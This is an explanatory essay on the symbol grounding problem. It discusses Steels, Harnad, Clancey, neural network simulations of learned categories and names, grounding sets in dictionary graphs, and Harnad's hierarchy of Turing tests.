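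In *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?* (2008), the AI researcher Luc Steels used the robot Shakey to ask what the grounding problem demands. He describes how a person could order Shakey to go into the next room and up to a big pyramid in one corner. To obey, the robot had to look around, build a model of what it saw, parse the order, use the model to work out what the words referred to, and then plan and carry out its moves. It could do all this, though slowly, on a computer about as powerful as the processor in a modern hotel doorknob.

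Steels calls a symbol grounded if there is an effective method for determining which objects it applies to, such as a classifier that uses sensor data to check whether an object fits the concept. The robot Shakey had such methods for its words. Steels's first reaction to the question of whether a robot can deal with grounded symbols was therefore "yes", and he suspected that some of the philosophical fuss came from ignorance of what robots like Shakey had done.

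Steels thought one part of the criticism was justified, however. Nils Nilsson and Shakey's other designers had done the hard work of deciding what "big" and "pyramid" should mean for a robot. A designer could count a pyramid as big if it is above a certain height, if it is taller than the other pyramids in the room, or if it takes up much of the camera's view. Under the last definition, a pyramid could become big just because the robot moved closer to it. Shakey's designers also programmed the mechanisms that tied words and sentences to their meanings. Steels concluded that "the semantics therefore came from us, humans."

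Steels says that by the late 1970s, AI researchers had their own reasons to stop hand-coding methods for linking symbols to the world. To work at all, the methods had to be hugely complicated, specific to one domain and sensitive to context. Researchers turned to supervised learning, in which a system sees examples and counterexamples of situations where a symbol is appropriate. Steels was impressed by robots that Deb Roy and his collaborators had trained this way. They gave a robot with a camera example sentences together with situations, and it gradually learned to use the words in new situations.

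He still didn't think that this solved the problem, and he believed it never would. The robot now works out its own methods for applying a word, but a person sets up its world, chooses the examples and counterexamples, and takes the words and the concepts behind them from an existing human language. Steels read Harnad as asking for more. On his reading, a robot with grounded symbols must itself establish the whole network of links between its symbols, its concepts and the world. (He went on to build robots that invent their own words.)

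If he is right, both the programmed and the taught versions of the CAT robot fail. But an opposing reply makes the connection seem much easier to establish than Steels does.

### Connecting it "in the right way"

A symbolist such as Fodor can agree that the robot without a camera has no connection to cats, but reply that someone need only connect it to the world "in the right way". Harnad found that many symbolists thought of the mind as a self-contained module for manipulating symbols, which needed only peripheral devices to "see" the objects its symbols were about.

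Suppose someone attaches a camera to the version of the robot that worked from typed notes. The camera supplies a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point in the image. The program has rules for CAT and MAT but none for grids of numbers. The robot needs a way to turn the grid into CAT when the cat is asleep on the sofa, under the table in the dark, or walking away, but not when the camera is pointed at a fox cub or a fur hat. How to do this is most of what we would want a theory of recognising cats to explain, and the phrase "in the right way" leaves it unexplained. Harnad added that if every defining word in the Chinese dictionary were connected to the world in the right way, we would hardly need the words they define.

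Harnad returned to the reply in *Symbol Grounding and the Origin of Language* (2002), using the comparison of a robot that works perfectly in a simulated world but is helpless in the real one. Its designer could insist that the robot only needs to be connected to the real world in the right way, but the fault may well lie inside the robot, because its internal processes were never suited to real surroundings. Designing internal states that can connect with the world at all may be the hardest part of modelling a mind.

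This shows that Fodor's answer is unfinished, though it could still be true. Harnad granted that if symbolists ever specified the right connection, they would have a theory of meaning that covered both the symbols and the things they stand for. In his own proposal, which runs from sensory input to names, he tries to specify that connection.

Boyle (1993), in *Transduction and Degree of Grounding*, had the opposite worry, that even a working camera might not make enough difference. He imagined a computer that stores its camera images as bitmaps and uses them as its symbols. Their shapes are not arbitrary, since a bitmap of a cat depends on what the cat looks like. But inside the computer, they have effects only by matching patterns in rules. If a bitmap fits the left-hand side of a rule, the computer performs the action on the right-hand side, and any other shape that fitted the same rule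 would work equally well. Boyle concluded that such symbols are not grounded "all the way through", and that the same might be true of Harnad's robot.

Harnad replied to Boyle that the amount of pattern matching in the processing is an empirical question, which people will answer by finding out what kind of robot can do everything a person can. He denied that there were degrees of grounding to settle in advance. Boyle is right that the token CAT could have any shape once the robot has produced it. But which animals lead the robot to produce the token, and what the robot does next, are not arbitrary, and an observer can check both.

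### A test of autonomy

Harnad described what an observer should look for when a grounded robot tokens (produces an instance of) the string THE CAT IS ON THE MAT. People can interpret the string, and the robot also interacts with the cat and the mat in a way that fits the interpretation. The robot does this autonomously, so it will "continue to pick out cats when it tokens CAT" even if nobody reads the token.

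We can apply this to the imagined robot by replacing CAT with 4417 everywhere in its program and on its screen, without telling the owner. If the robot has no camera, she reads 4417 ON MAT and doesn't know what to look for, so the symbol is no longer connected to the cat. If it has a camera and either the programmer's procedure or the trained network, it still rolls up to the cat. Unlike Harnad's substitution in Dietrich's Lisp example, this one lets an observer use the robot's behaviour as evidence of what the symbol means.

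The test does need an observer, who uses her own understanding of the word "cat" to judge whether the things the robot picks out are cats. Harnad conceded that to say the robot's dealings with cats fit the meaning of its symbols is "still just interpretation", though both the rules and the robot's behaviour now constrain that interpretation. But the observer only judges the result, and the robot would pick out the same animals without her.

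Harnad suggested that anyone who doubts this step aside and let the robot interact with the world, for a lifetime if necessary. He had in mind a robot that nobody could tell from a person by what it says or by what it does with the things it talks about. A machine that can only name things falls far short of that, and he called it "a static sensory classifying device". So no version of the CAT robot would count as grounded in his full sense. The comparison still isolates one condition for grounding, that the link must work without an interpreter, and the robots with cameras meet it on a very small scale.

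### Who made the link, and what it needs now

Steels's verdict on the robots with cameras seems to differ from the result of the autonomy test because Steels asks who set up the link between CAT and cats, while the test is about what keeps the link working now.

The way children learn words shows why the difference matters. A parent points to a cat and says "cat", and perhaps corrects the child for calling a rabbit a cat. Years later the child recognises cats without the parent's help, and we don't say that the word still gets its meaning from the parent. (People never learn to pick out what some of their words stand for, and may go on relying on others for those.) If a symbol learned from a teacher could not count as grounded, much of human vocabulary would not count either.

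| Case | Did another mind set up the link? | Does the link need another mind now? |
|---|---|---|
| CAT robot with a keyboard and screen | Yes | Yes |
| Shakey | Yes | No, for the tasks it could do |
| CAT robot trained on labelled pictures | Partly | No |
| Child who learned "cat" from a parent | Partly | No |
| Frog born able to detect bugs | No | No |

Shakey clearly fails if an agent must set up its own links, but it may pass if the links only have to no longer depend on anyone. Someone had to give it the command about the pyramid, but no designer then had to look at the camera image and tell it which object was the pyramid.

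Harnad mostly supports the demand that a system's symbols not depend on an outside interpreter in the present. His 1990 paper proposed only two tests for whether an interpretation belongs to a system: whether the system meets the eight requirements for a symbol system, and whether it can discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Neither test depends on where the system's abilities came from. His own scheme also allows for a teacher, since its network learns from images paired with "feedback indicating their names". If Harnad shared Steels's objection to supervised learning, he would have to reject his own solution.

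Harnad's later papers allow links with several kinds of origin. Replying to Touretzky, he suggested that people's stripe detectors might be largely inborn, while their horse detectors needed a good deal of learning. The frog in the table is also his example. He called this kind of inheritance "Darwinian theft" because the animal gets its categories without working for them. Evolution is not a mind, so inborn detectors alone don't show that a designer may install a link. But he also allowed people to acquire categories by "symbolic theft", when someone who already has a category describes it to them. His example is a mushroom picker who learns from a friend that toadstools are white with red spots. If the picker already knows what those words mean, the description is enough to pick out toadstools without the friend, even though the friend supplied the link.

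One passage in the 1990 paper fits Steels's reading better. Harnad wrote that the connection between a sensory category and its objects rests partly on internal changes that a system acquires by interacting with those objects over time. He also expected people to learn most of their categories, but his reason was that evolution could hardly have anticipated every category a person might need. He did not say that an inborn category would be ungrounded.

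There is still a reason to ask about origins, because a theory of mind ought to explain how anyone came to have meaningful symbols. Saying that a designer worked out what they should mean assumes a designer who already has some, and the origin of those symbols needs explaining too. This regress is easier to stop than the regress of interpreters. If every symbol needs an interpreter now, an endless series of interpreters must all be at work at once. The regress of origins stops if some links, somewhere in the past, arose without an earlier mind to set them up. Harnad made the same point about categories that people acquire from descriptions: it "cannot be symbolic theft all the way down". The regress of origins therefore shows that not every link can come from a teacher or a designer, but not that a particular robot must have made its own.

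Steels could reply that the robots he criticises never create any links, whereas people do so all the time. He called learning from human examples a very important step, but said it could not be the only one, because human minds also invent, adopt and negotiate symbols. It is fair to complain that such robots lack an ability people have, but this is a weaker claim than saying that the links they do have are not their own. Even a frog might fail the strictest form of the demand, which allows an agent no meanings in advance, whether built in or supplied from outside.

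The two demands also converge over time. Shakey could find pyramids in rooms that its designers had prepared for, but the designers would have to write new methods for new kinds of objects. Even a link that needs no interpreter may need someone to repair it. Harnad expected people's categories to be provisional too. Mushroom pickers who move to new territory may find that the features they relied on now mislead them, and must learn others. A robot that could match a person for a lifetime would have to do the same. Applied over a lifetime, the demand about present dependence therefore requires a robot that can form and revise links without a designer, even if a designer gave it some to begin with.

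### The observer's words and the robot's states

The autonomy test is vulnerable to a mistake by the people who carry it out. When they see a robot roll up to a cat and describe it as picking out cats, they can easily assume that something in the robot corresponds to their description. The AI researcher William Clancey warned against this assumption in *The Frame of Reference Problem in Cognitive Modeling* (1989). He asked whether a robot's representations belong to the robot, its designer or an observer. He wanted to distinguish the designer's assumptions about what the world contains, the robot's actual interaction with its surroundings, and the observer's theories about patterns in the robot's behaviour.

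One of Clancey's examples is AARON, a program by Harold Cohen that drew people standing in gardens. Viewers see three-dimensional scenes in the drawings, but according to Clancey the program contained no such scenes. It followed simple two-dimensional constraints, such as finding enough space for the next figure, and the viewer supplied the depth. AARON still depended on its designer, though, because any description of the world that Cohen built in would limit what it could draw. Clancey thought this was true of every program he discussed. Even after a designer compiles a program or a learning process transforms it, he argued, it still embodies the designer's view of what kinds of things there are.

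*Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents* (Pfeifer and Scheier, 1998) describes a plainer case. Simple robots called Didabots were put into an arena with randomly scattered styrofoam cubes. After about twenty minutes, the cubes were along the wall or in a few clusters, as if the robots had been tidying up. Each robot had only a small network that made it turn right when its left sensor was stimulated and left when its right sensor was. It had no mechanism for clustering and no internal representation of cubes, pushing or clusters. The result depended on exactly where the sensors were, and when they were at the front, the robots avoided the cubes most of the time.

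Similarly, suppose the robot's procedure responds to anything furry that moves at ankle height, and the cat is the only such thing in the house. The robot would pass the autonomy test for years. If the owner then bought a rabbit, the robot would token CAT and roll up to the rabbit, and she would find that her description was more specific than the robot's procedure. To find out what CAT is connected with, an observer has to vary the robot's surroundings, for example by introducing a rabbit, a toy cat and a cat that is lying still.

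The Didabots raise a further difficulty because they have no symbols to test. If an observer describes what they do as "cluster", that symbol is only in the observer's notebook. Harnad insisted that he had coined "grounding" for symbols, and that a network that only detects a feature doesn't yet have any. Before anyone can ask whether a robot's symbol depends on an interpreter, they have to find the symbol in the robot. Shakey's designers could do this easily because they had programmed the link between "pyramid" and pyramids. A network that learns from examples doesn't come with a list of its symbols.

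## Harnad's proposal: connecting names to things through the senses

In Harnad's own proposal, the symbols are the names that a network learns to give to things. He began his sketch of the proposal in the 1990 paper by listing what people can do with objects and events. They can tell them apart, manipulate, identify and describe them, and respond to other people's descriptions. He left manipulation aside because he expected his account of the senses to carry over to movement, and tried to build up the other abilities in stages. His example was a person who has never seen a zebra but recognises the first one they meet.

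### From the image of a horse to the word "zebra"

A horse casts an image on the retina of anyone who looks at it. The pattern that an object casts on a system's sensors is called a sensory projection. A person who sees two horses can judge whether they look the same and, if not, how different they are. Harnad calls this discrimination. To explain it, he proposed iconic representations, or icons, which are internal copies that preserve the shape of the sensory projection. The system lays one icon over another and registers how much they differ, so it doesn't need an observer inside it to look at them.

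Someone can tell two animals apart without knowing what either one is. Identification requires assigning a single input to a category and naming it, such as calling an animal a horse rather than a mule or a donkey. Icons, the internal copies of sensory images, are not enough for this. A horse casts a different image from every angle and distance, and images of horses shade into those of mules and donkeys. A system with only icons would have no way to tell which of them were of horses.

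Harnad therefore added categorical representations, which are icons filtered to keep only the features that reliably separate members of a category from the things a system could mistake for them. The right features depend on what else is around, so a system may have to replace them, as the mushroom pickers had to when they moved to new territory. Harnad borrows an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, in which people use the word "gold" for a shiny yellow metal and then discover fool's gold, which looks the same, so they keep the word and can look for better features.

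One objection is that the members of a category may have no common features to find. Many people took Wittgenstein to have shown that games share only overlapping family resemblances. Research on how people categorise seemed to confirm this, and Fodor cited the lack of common features as a reason to think that concepts are largely inborn. Harnad replied in 1990 that nobody had looked properly, because people can't find the features by introspection and learning networks were too new for anyone to know what they could find. In his 2002 paper, he argued that if people reliably sort images of chairs from images of other things, something in the images must make this possible. This holds even if concepts are inborn, because evolution can't produce a detector for a difference that never reaches the senses. He added that the shared basis could be a rule that contains "not", "or" or "if", or a probabilistic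 rule, rather than one feature that every chair has.

This reply makes the claim harder to refute but also weaker. Any finite set of pictures satisfies some rule with enough "or"s in it, because the rule can just list the pictures. Such a list doesn't cover new chairs, so the claim worth testing is that a system can learn a rule that does.

Once the system has a detector for horses, it can attach a name to the detector's output. Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn both to detect horses and to name them, using icons and feedback about their names. Stricter versions of the grounding demand raise the question of whether the person giving the feedback is an outside interpreter. The system now produces HORSE whenever it sees a horse, and an observer will be tempted to interpret this as "This is a horse."

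Harnad thought the observer would be wrong. A feature detector doesn't mean anything, and neither does a name that is only a response to one. The system has no way to use "this", "a" or "is", and it can't put HORSE into any other sentence. A set of such names is "just an inert taxonomy". They become symbols when the system can combine them by rules into strings that say which things belong to which categories. If the system has learned HORSE and STRIPES from experience, someone can give it a third name by description alone:

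ZEBRA = HORSE & STRIPES

Both terms joined by the "&" have to describe the same animal, since a horse next to a striped awning is not a zebra. Harnad's general form for such strings, "An X is a Y that is Z", makes this clear.

Suppose the system now meets its first zebra. The animal casts a projection on the sensors, and the system forms an icon of it. The horse detector and the stripe detector both respond, so the system produces HORSE and STRIPES. These match the stored string, and the system produces ZEBRA. It has no zebra detector and has never received feedback about a zebra, but it can pick one out without an interpreter. Harnad said that ZEBRA inherits its grounding from the two names in its description. He believed that the rest of a language could be grounded in the same way, with the help of a few logical words such as "not", "and" and "all", but he did not explain how a system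 would acquire those words.

Harnad also did not insist that people connect the words HORSE and STRIPES directly to the senses. Some words must be connected that way, and most categories are probably a mixture of sensory features and description. He kept meaning separate from grounding, and wrote in 2002 that meaning also requires that it feel like something to think the thought.

### Two constraints on one symbol

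A pure symbol system, like the toy one with X's and O's, works equally well with tokens of any shape and on any hardware. Harnad (1995), in *Grounding Symbols in Sensorimotor Categories with Neural Networks*, described a grounded system as giving up its independence of any particular hardware in exchange for independence of any interpreter. In his scheme, a symbol includes an arbitrary token, such as HORSE, along with the network that produces the token and the sensory projections that activate the network. The network and projections are not arbitrary in shape. Syntax limits how the system can combine its symbols, and the sensory side of each symbol restricts their use further.

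For example, the rules of syntax allow ZEBRA = FISH & STRIPES as readily as ZEBRA = HORSE & STRIPES. With the fish definition, however, the system's detectors would lead it to apply the name to striped fish and not to striped horses. Harnad held that the sensory constraint comes first and the syntactic one is built on it.

Harnad concluded that a mind has no free-standing symbolic module comparable to a computer's software. He thought that research working down from symbols would never meet research working up from the senses, though many researchers expected it to. In his view, separating the symbols from the detectors would cut them off from their meanings and leave them defined only by other symbols, as in the Chinese dictionary.

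This is the least developed part of the proposal. Harnad knew of no formal analysis of such doubly constrained systems, and in 1995 he still left the question of how the two constraints interact to future theory and experiment. The zebra example also fits a simpler design, in which detectors produce tokens and an ordinary program processes them. Boyle's complaint that the symbols are not grounded "all the way through" would apply to that design. To answer it, Harnad needed evidence that the sensory side keeps affecting the symbols after the system has named something.

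### How sorting changes what a network registers

Harnad looked for this evidence in categorical perception, an effect in which things in the same category look more alike, and things in different categories less alike, than one would expect from their physical differences. Colour is the standard example. The wavelength of light varies smoothly, but people see a band of greens and a band of blues with only a small uncertain area between them.

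People are born with the colour effect, but training can produce similar effects. The psychologist Robert Goldstone trained people to sort shapes that varied in size and brightness. Afterwards they were worse at noticing small differences within a category, and in some cases better at noticing differences between categories. Harnad and his colleagues found similar changes when people learned to sort newborn chicks by sex, or photographs of a pair of identical twins. Harnad asked why sorting things into the same category should make them look more alike. He suggested that when a sorting task is hard, learning to see members of a category as similar may be how people manage to do it.

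Harnad, Hanson and Lubin (1995), in *Learned Categorical Perception in Neural Nets*, reproduced the effect in small networks. The inputs represented twelve lines of increasing length, which the networks had to sort into short (lines 1 to 4), medium (5 to 8) and long (9 to 12). Between its input and output, each network had three hidden units. The activations of these units for a line X are three numbers, x₁, x₂ and x₃, which place the line at a point in a three-dimensional space. The distance between lines X and Y is then

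√((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + (x₃ − y₃)²).

The researchers first trained each network to reproduce the line it received, and measured the distances between all pairs of lines. They then trained it to name the line's category as well, and measured again. In almost every case, lines in the same category had moved closer together and lines in different categories had moved further apart.

This happened with six different ways of coding the lines. In an earlier version with eight lines, one code represented line 4 as 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0, which is as arbitrary as a name. Another represented it as 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0, which works like an icon because it preserves some of the shape of a real line. When the researchers taught the names of only the first and last lines in each category, a network with the arbitrary code failed on the lines in between, while one with a blurred version of the icon-like code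 sorted them correctly. So the shape of the sensory data helped the network apply its names to new cases, as Harnad's model requires, though lines that differ only in length are about the easiest case possible.

Harnad called the closing up of categories "a trivial result for a gradient-descent network", one that learns by making small changes that reduce its errors. Training the network to reproduce the lines spreads their points as far apart as possible, so it can hardly learn to sort them without moving some of them back together. The result may explain the effect in people, but it doesn't show that a sensory constraint carries over to names that a system learns from description, which the zebra example requires.

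### Testing the zebra

Cangelosi, Greco and Harnad tested this in *From Robotic Toil to Symbolic Theft* (2000) with ten networks of the same design but different random starting weights. Each had a seven-by-seven "retina" of 49 input units and six more inputs for the names "circle", "ellipse", "square", "rectangle", "symmetric" and "asymmetric". All the inputs fed into the same five hidden units, and the outputs had the same layout as the inputs. The training set had 64 images of each of the four shapes, in eight sizes and eight positions.

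Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to respond to each image with the largest example of that shape. This took 10,000 rounds through all 256 images.
2. It learned to give the shape's name as well, over 2,000 rounds.
3. For 1,000 rounds the retina received nothing. The network received only pairs of names, such as "circle" with "symmetric" or "ellipse" with "asymmetric", and had to reproduce both.

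Categorical perception appeared in the hidden units. In the first stage, the average distance between the centres of the four categories rose from 0.15 to 1.14, and the spread within categories fell from 0.315 to 0.2. Naming reduced the spread within categories a little further, to 0.172.

The researchers then showed each network the images alone and checked whether it labelled circles and squares symmetric, and ellipses and rectangles asymmetric. No network had ever received either word together with an image. Eight of the ten succeeded, which meant labelling at least half the images of every shape correctly. Overall, 92 per cent of the answers were right. The researchers also trained ten control networks that skipped the naming stage and so had no grounded names to build on. Three of these succeeded, and 63 per cent of their answers were right, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing.

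Three successes out of ten is a lot for networks that should have had no basis for succeeding. Cangelosi and colleagues explained that circles and squares already lay closer to each other in the hidden units than to the other shapes, so the category "symmetric" was partly formed before it was named. They reported a highly significant difference between the two groups, but their calculation treated 2,560 answers as independent when they came from only ten networks per group. Eight successes against three is much weaker evidence.

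They also tested the zebra example. New networks learned to name pictures of horses, turtles, stripes and spots, and then learned from names alone that "horse" with "stripes" is "zebra" and that "turtle" with "spots" is an invented animal, the "sportoise". Eight of the ten networks, and none of the ten controls, could then name pictures of both new animals. The trained networks clearly did better on the sportoise, with an average success rate of 90 per cent against the controls' 10. Their advantage on the zebra is unclear, because they averaged 78 per cent against the controls' 61, and four of the controls named every zebra correctly. (The paper gives the controls' overall success rate as 7 per cent, which doesn't match its network-by-network results.) Perhaps most controls tended to answer "zebra", since nine of them never recognised a sportoise.

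These networks show one way the sensory side of a symbol can keep its influence. Names and images pass through the same five hidden units, so what a network learns about the word "circle" affects its response to circles. But the networks have hardly any syntax. Each receives two names at once, in no order, so it couldn't distinguish "the horse has stripes" from "the stripes have a horse". The simulation therefore tests whether grounding can pass from one name to another, but leaves out most of what made Harnad want symbols.

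### Learning by trial and by hearsay

If names can pass on their grounding, creatures can learn by "symbolic theft", as the mushroom picker learned about toadstools from a friend. Harnad contrasted this with "sensorimotor toil", which is learning by trial and error. In *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft over Sensorimotor Toil*, Cangelosi and Harnad compared the two in a simulated world of 400 cells and 40 mushrooms. Foragers had to eat mushrooms with spotted tops and mark the location of those with dark stalks. If a mushroom had both, they had to eat it, mark its location and return there later. Three other features were irrelevant. Each forager was a network with eight inputs, five hidden units and eight outputs, which controlled its movements, its actions and its calls of EAT, MARK and RETURN.

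The population had 100 foragers. In each generation, the best 20 had five offspring each, which inherited their parents' starting weights with random mutations but nothing the parents had learned. For 200 generations, all foragers learned by trial to eat and mark, and to make the matching calls. After that, they had a second stage of life for learning to return. Some learned it as before, from the mushrooms' features, while others received only another forager's calls.

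The best foragers that learned from calls correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms on average, and the best that learned from features returned to 44.1. When the researchers started with equal numbers of both kinds and let them compete to reproduce, those that learned from calls took over the whole population in fewer than ten generations. The distance in the hidden units between the "return" mushrooms and those that foragers should only eat was also greater after learning from calls (1.25) than after learning by trial (1.10).

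The comparison favours hearsay by design. A forager that learned from features had to discover which two of the five mattered, while the calls left out the irrelevant ones. The hearsay learners also received corrections while they learned when to return, so they did not acquire the category from a description alone. The outcome also depends on the supply of mushrooms. In related simulations where mushrooms were scarce and a forager that called out could lose its meal to the listener, learning by trial and error outcompeted hearsay and the foragers stopped calling. Even when conditions favoured hearsay, it worked only because every forager had first learned to eat and mark by trial and error.

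### How many words need direct grounding

A learner must learn some words through the senses before descriptions can supply the rest. In *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?*, Blondin Massé, Chicoisne and colleagues (2008) turned the question of how many into a problem about graphs. Every word in a dictionary becomes a point, and an arrow runs from each word to every word whose definition contains it. A cycle is a path along the arrows that returns to its starting point.

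Suppose a learner already knows a set of words, U. The learner can look up every word whose definition uses only words in U, add those words to the ones already known, and repeat until there are no more words to add. If the learner ends up knowing every word in the dictionary, U is a grounding set. Blondin Massé and colleagues proved that a set of words is a grounding set exactly when removing it leaves no cycle in the graph of definitions.

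The proof has two halves. If U contains no word from some cycle, the learner can't work out any word in that cycle, because each word's definition contains the previous word, so none can be learned first. If U contains a word from every cycle, we can start at any word the learner doesn't know, move to an unknown word in its definition, then to an unknown word in that word's definition, and so on. The path can't return to an earlier word, because that would make a cycle of unknown words. Since the dictionary is finite, the path must stop at a word whose definition the learner fully understands. The learner can therefore always add another word until none remain.

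A dictionary of eight words is small enough to solve by hand. As in the studies of real dictionaries, only content words count, and the small grammatical words don't. (The quagga was a kind of zebra, now extinct, with few stripes on its hindquarters.)

| Word | Definition | Content words in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| animal | a horse or the like | horse |
| foot | a hoof or the like | hoof |
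| hoof | the foot of a horse | foot, horse |
| horse | an animal with hooves | animal, hoof |
| line | a stripe | stripe |
| stripe | a line on an animal | line, animal |
| zebra | a horse with stripes | horse, stripe |
| quagga | a zebra with fewer stripes | zebra, stripe |

No definition uses "quagga", so it can't be part of a cycle and we can cross it out. After that, no remaining definition uses "zebra", so we can cross it out too. The other six words each appear in some remaining definition. They form the kernel, the part of a dictionary left after repeatedly removing words that no remaining definition uses.

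Within the kernel, "animal", "horse", "hoof" and "foot" all lead to one another along the arrows, and none of their definitions needs a word from outside the group. Such a group is called the core. "Line" and "stripe" also lead to each other, but "stripe" depends on "animal", which is in the core. Small groups like this are called satellites.

The kernel has four cycles: animal and horse, horse and hoof, hoof and foot, and line and stripe. The first, third and fourth have no words in common, so a grounding set needs at least three words. "Horse", "hoof" and "stripe" are enough, because a learner who knows them can look up "animal", "foot", "line" and "zebra", and then "quagga". Not every set of three works. A learner who starts with "animal", "foot" and "stripe" can work out "line" but then gets stuck, because "horse" and "hoof" define each other. There are six three-word grounding sets,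 each with two words from the core and one from the satellite.

Finding the smallest grounding set is far harder for real dictionaries. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every graph. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues nevertheless found the smallest set for two dictionaries for learners of English, Cambridge and Longman, and came close for Merriam-Webster and the lexical database WordNet. The publishers of the two learners' dictionaries had meant to write every definition with a vocabulary of 2,000 words, but the researchers found that they had used other words too.

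| | Cambridge | Longman | Merriam-Webster | WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words (first meanings only) | 25,132 | 31,026 | 91,388 | 85,195 |
| Kernel | 2,241 | 2,326 | 10,955 | 9,802 |
| Core | 2,009 | 1,786 | 7,977 | 6,392 |
| Satellites | 232 | 540 | 2,978 | 3,410 |
| Smallest grounding set | 373 | 452 | 1,396 (nearly smallest) | 1,094 (nearly smallest) |

The kernel is about a tenth of each dictionary, and the smallest grounding set is about 1.5 per cent or less. In principle, someone who knew 373 well-chosen words could learn the other 24,759 in the Cambridge dictionary from definitions. Each dictionary has a huge number of smallest grounding sets, all of them inside the kernel.

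These figures depend on several simplifications. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues used only the first meaning of each word and treated each definition as an unordered collection of content words, which leaves out "not", "if" and the other logical words that Harnad's scheme requires. Their method also assumes that a reader who knows every content word in a definition understands the definition, though dictionary definitions are only approximate. The researchers thought that almost certainly nobody learns one grounding set from experience and everything else from definitions. People mix experience with description all their lives. Still, the figures make it more plausible that a system could manage with few detectors, since it would have to learn hundreds of words from experience rather than tens of thousands.

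### Abstract words

Nobody has ever seen goodness or truth, so it isn't obvious how the senses could ground the words for them. Harnad answered with the example of a "Peekaboo Unicorn", a one-horned horse that vanishes without a trace whenever anyone turns their senses or a measuring instrument on it. Nobody could ever sense one, but anyone who has already grounded "horse", "horn", "sense", "measuring instrument" and "vanish" can understand the description. So a word can be grounded even if nobody can sense what it refers to, or if its referent doesn't exist.

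But "sense" and "vanish" are fairly abstract too, so they also need grounding. In the dictionary graph, every grounding set must include a word from every cycle. If a cycle consists entirely of abstract words, the learner has to acquire at least one of them without a definition. The fifteen-word example dictionary used by Blondin Massé and colleagues has such a cycle, in which "good" is defined as "not bad" and "bad" as "not good".

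They had expected the words at the bottom of real dictionaries to be mostly concrete, but the results were mixed. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues compared the parts of each dictionary with ratings of how concrete words are and how early people learn them. People learn core words earliest and use them most, but core words are *less* concrete than satellite words and about as concrete as the words outside the kernel. The differences were small, and many rare words had no ratings. Goulet, Blondin Massé and Abdenbi (2025), in *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions*, compared ordinary graphs of eight dictionaries with graphs built from a formal notation for the meaning of sentences. As they stripped down the meaning-based graphs, the remaining words were increasingly abstract and learned at younger ages. The ordinary graphs showed no clear trend. They had to discard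 many definitions when translating the dictionaries into the notation, so the pattern may partly reflect which definitions remained.

Abstract words can still be connected to experience. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues point out that "shape" is abstract in the sense that it is a property of properties, such as being round, but people can see shapes. A teacher can explain "glee" by pointing to people who look gleeful and have reason to be, and to others who don't. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that examples could even teach "misfortune", though they think people are more likely to learn it from a definition. If so, a learner could get into the cycle of "good" and "bad" through examples of good and bad fortune. The simulations don't test this, because their categories were lengths, shapes, stripes, spots and mushrooms.

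## The Turing test, where a human reader stays in the loop

The networks that learned "zebra" from "horse" and "stripes" then had to recognise a picture of a zebra, but a machine can take the Turing test, the best-known test of machine intelligence, without ever receiving a picture. The mathematician Alan Turing described the test in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), starting from a party game for three people. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* sets out the rules. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the man. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, while the woman tries to help. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth.

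Turing then gave the man's place to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would guess wrongly as often as before. He meant this question to replace "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In the version that became standard, the interrogator, or judge, converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is the person. Turing also predicted that by about 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes of questions. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction, though people sometimes take five minutes and 70 per cent to be the pass mark.

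The judge in the Turing test communicates through typed messages, so voice and appearance can't affect the decision, and the judge can't demand practical demonstrations. Turing thought that questions and answers could still cover almost any field of human activity. Harnad calls this written test T2, and his 1990 paper describes it as "symbols in and symbols out".

### The judge's two jobs

Suppose the judge asks what the witness had for breakfast, and the reply is "burnt toast, my alarm didn't go off". The judge supplies the meaning of this text by taking it to be about toast and an alarm clock, and she also decides whether a person wrote it.

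Someone who reads a letter from a friend interprets the text without having to judge whether a person or a program wrote it. A program can make that judgment, as in the experiments that *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) describes, where GPT-4 and later GPT-5 acted as interrogators alongside people. If the witness and the interrogator are both programs, the researchers can still read the transcripts, but the verdict doesn't show that the text means anything to anyone besides them.

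The judge in Turing's test supplies the meaning of the words she reads, which limits what a pass can show. This is not a defect, since a test of conversation needs a reader, just as a test of translation does. The judge connects "toast" with toast through her own experience of breakfast, and she would do so equally well whether the witness had eaten toast or only processed the word. People also pass the test, and their words do mean something to them. A pass therefore does not show whether a machine's words mean anything to it.

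Turing could reply that we also credit other people with minds because of how they behave, since nobody can observe another person's thoughts. If a machine behaves in the same way, we have no good reason to treat it differently. In *The Annotation Game*, Harnad (2008) accepts this reasoning but complains that Turing's words "imitation" and "game" make the test sound like a trick. Harnad thinks the machine must really have a person's abilities and be able to use them with anyone for a lifetime. He also finds it inconsistent that Turing rejected a Gallup poll as a way of settling what "thinking" means, then proposed a test that counts how many judges guess wrong.

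Harnad's main objection is that typed messages hide the candidate's looks but also prevent the judge from testing anything except talk. Turing wanted to separate people's intellectual abilities from their physical ones, but Harnad thinks he should have separated what a candidate can do from what it looks like.

### From toy tasks to T5

Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Turing*, placed the written test in a hierarchy in which each level keeps the demands of the one below it and adds more.

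| Level | What the candidate must match | What the level below leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| t1 (toy) | One human ability, such as playing chess | |
| T2 | Everything people can do in writing | A chess program can't discuss anything else |
| T3 | Also everything people can do with their senses and bodies | A pen-pal program can't go outside to see whether the moon is visible |
| T4 | Also the internal workings that a neuroscientist could measure | A T3 robot may have silicon chips where a person has neurons |
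| T5 | Also the materials, down to the last molecule | A T4 candidate may have working nerves made of synthetic material |

Harnad's hierarchy has no T1, only a t1, where the small "t" stands for "toy". He didn't count toys as candidates for the Turing test, because anyone can expose a chess program by asking it to do something else. In 2001 he thought all research on modelling the mind was still at this level. The boundaries between the higher levels are less clear. For example, he wasn't sure whether blushing belonged to T3 or T4.

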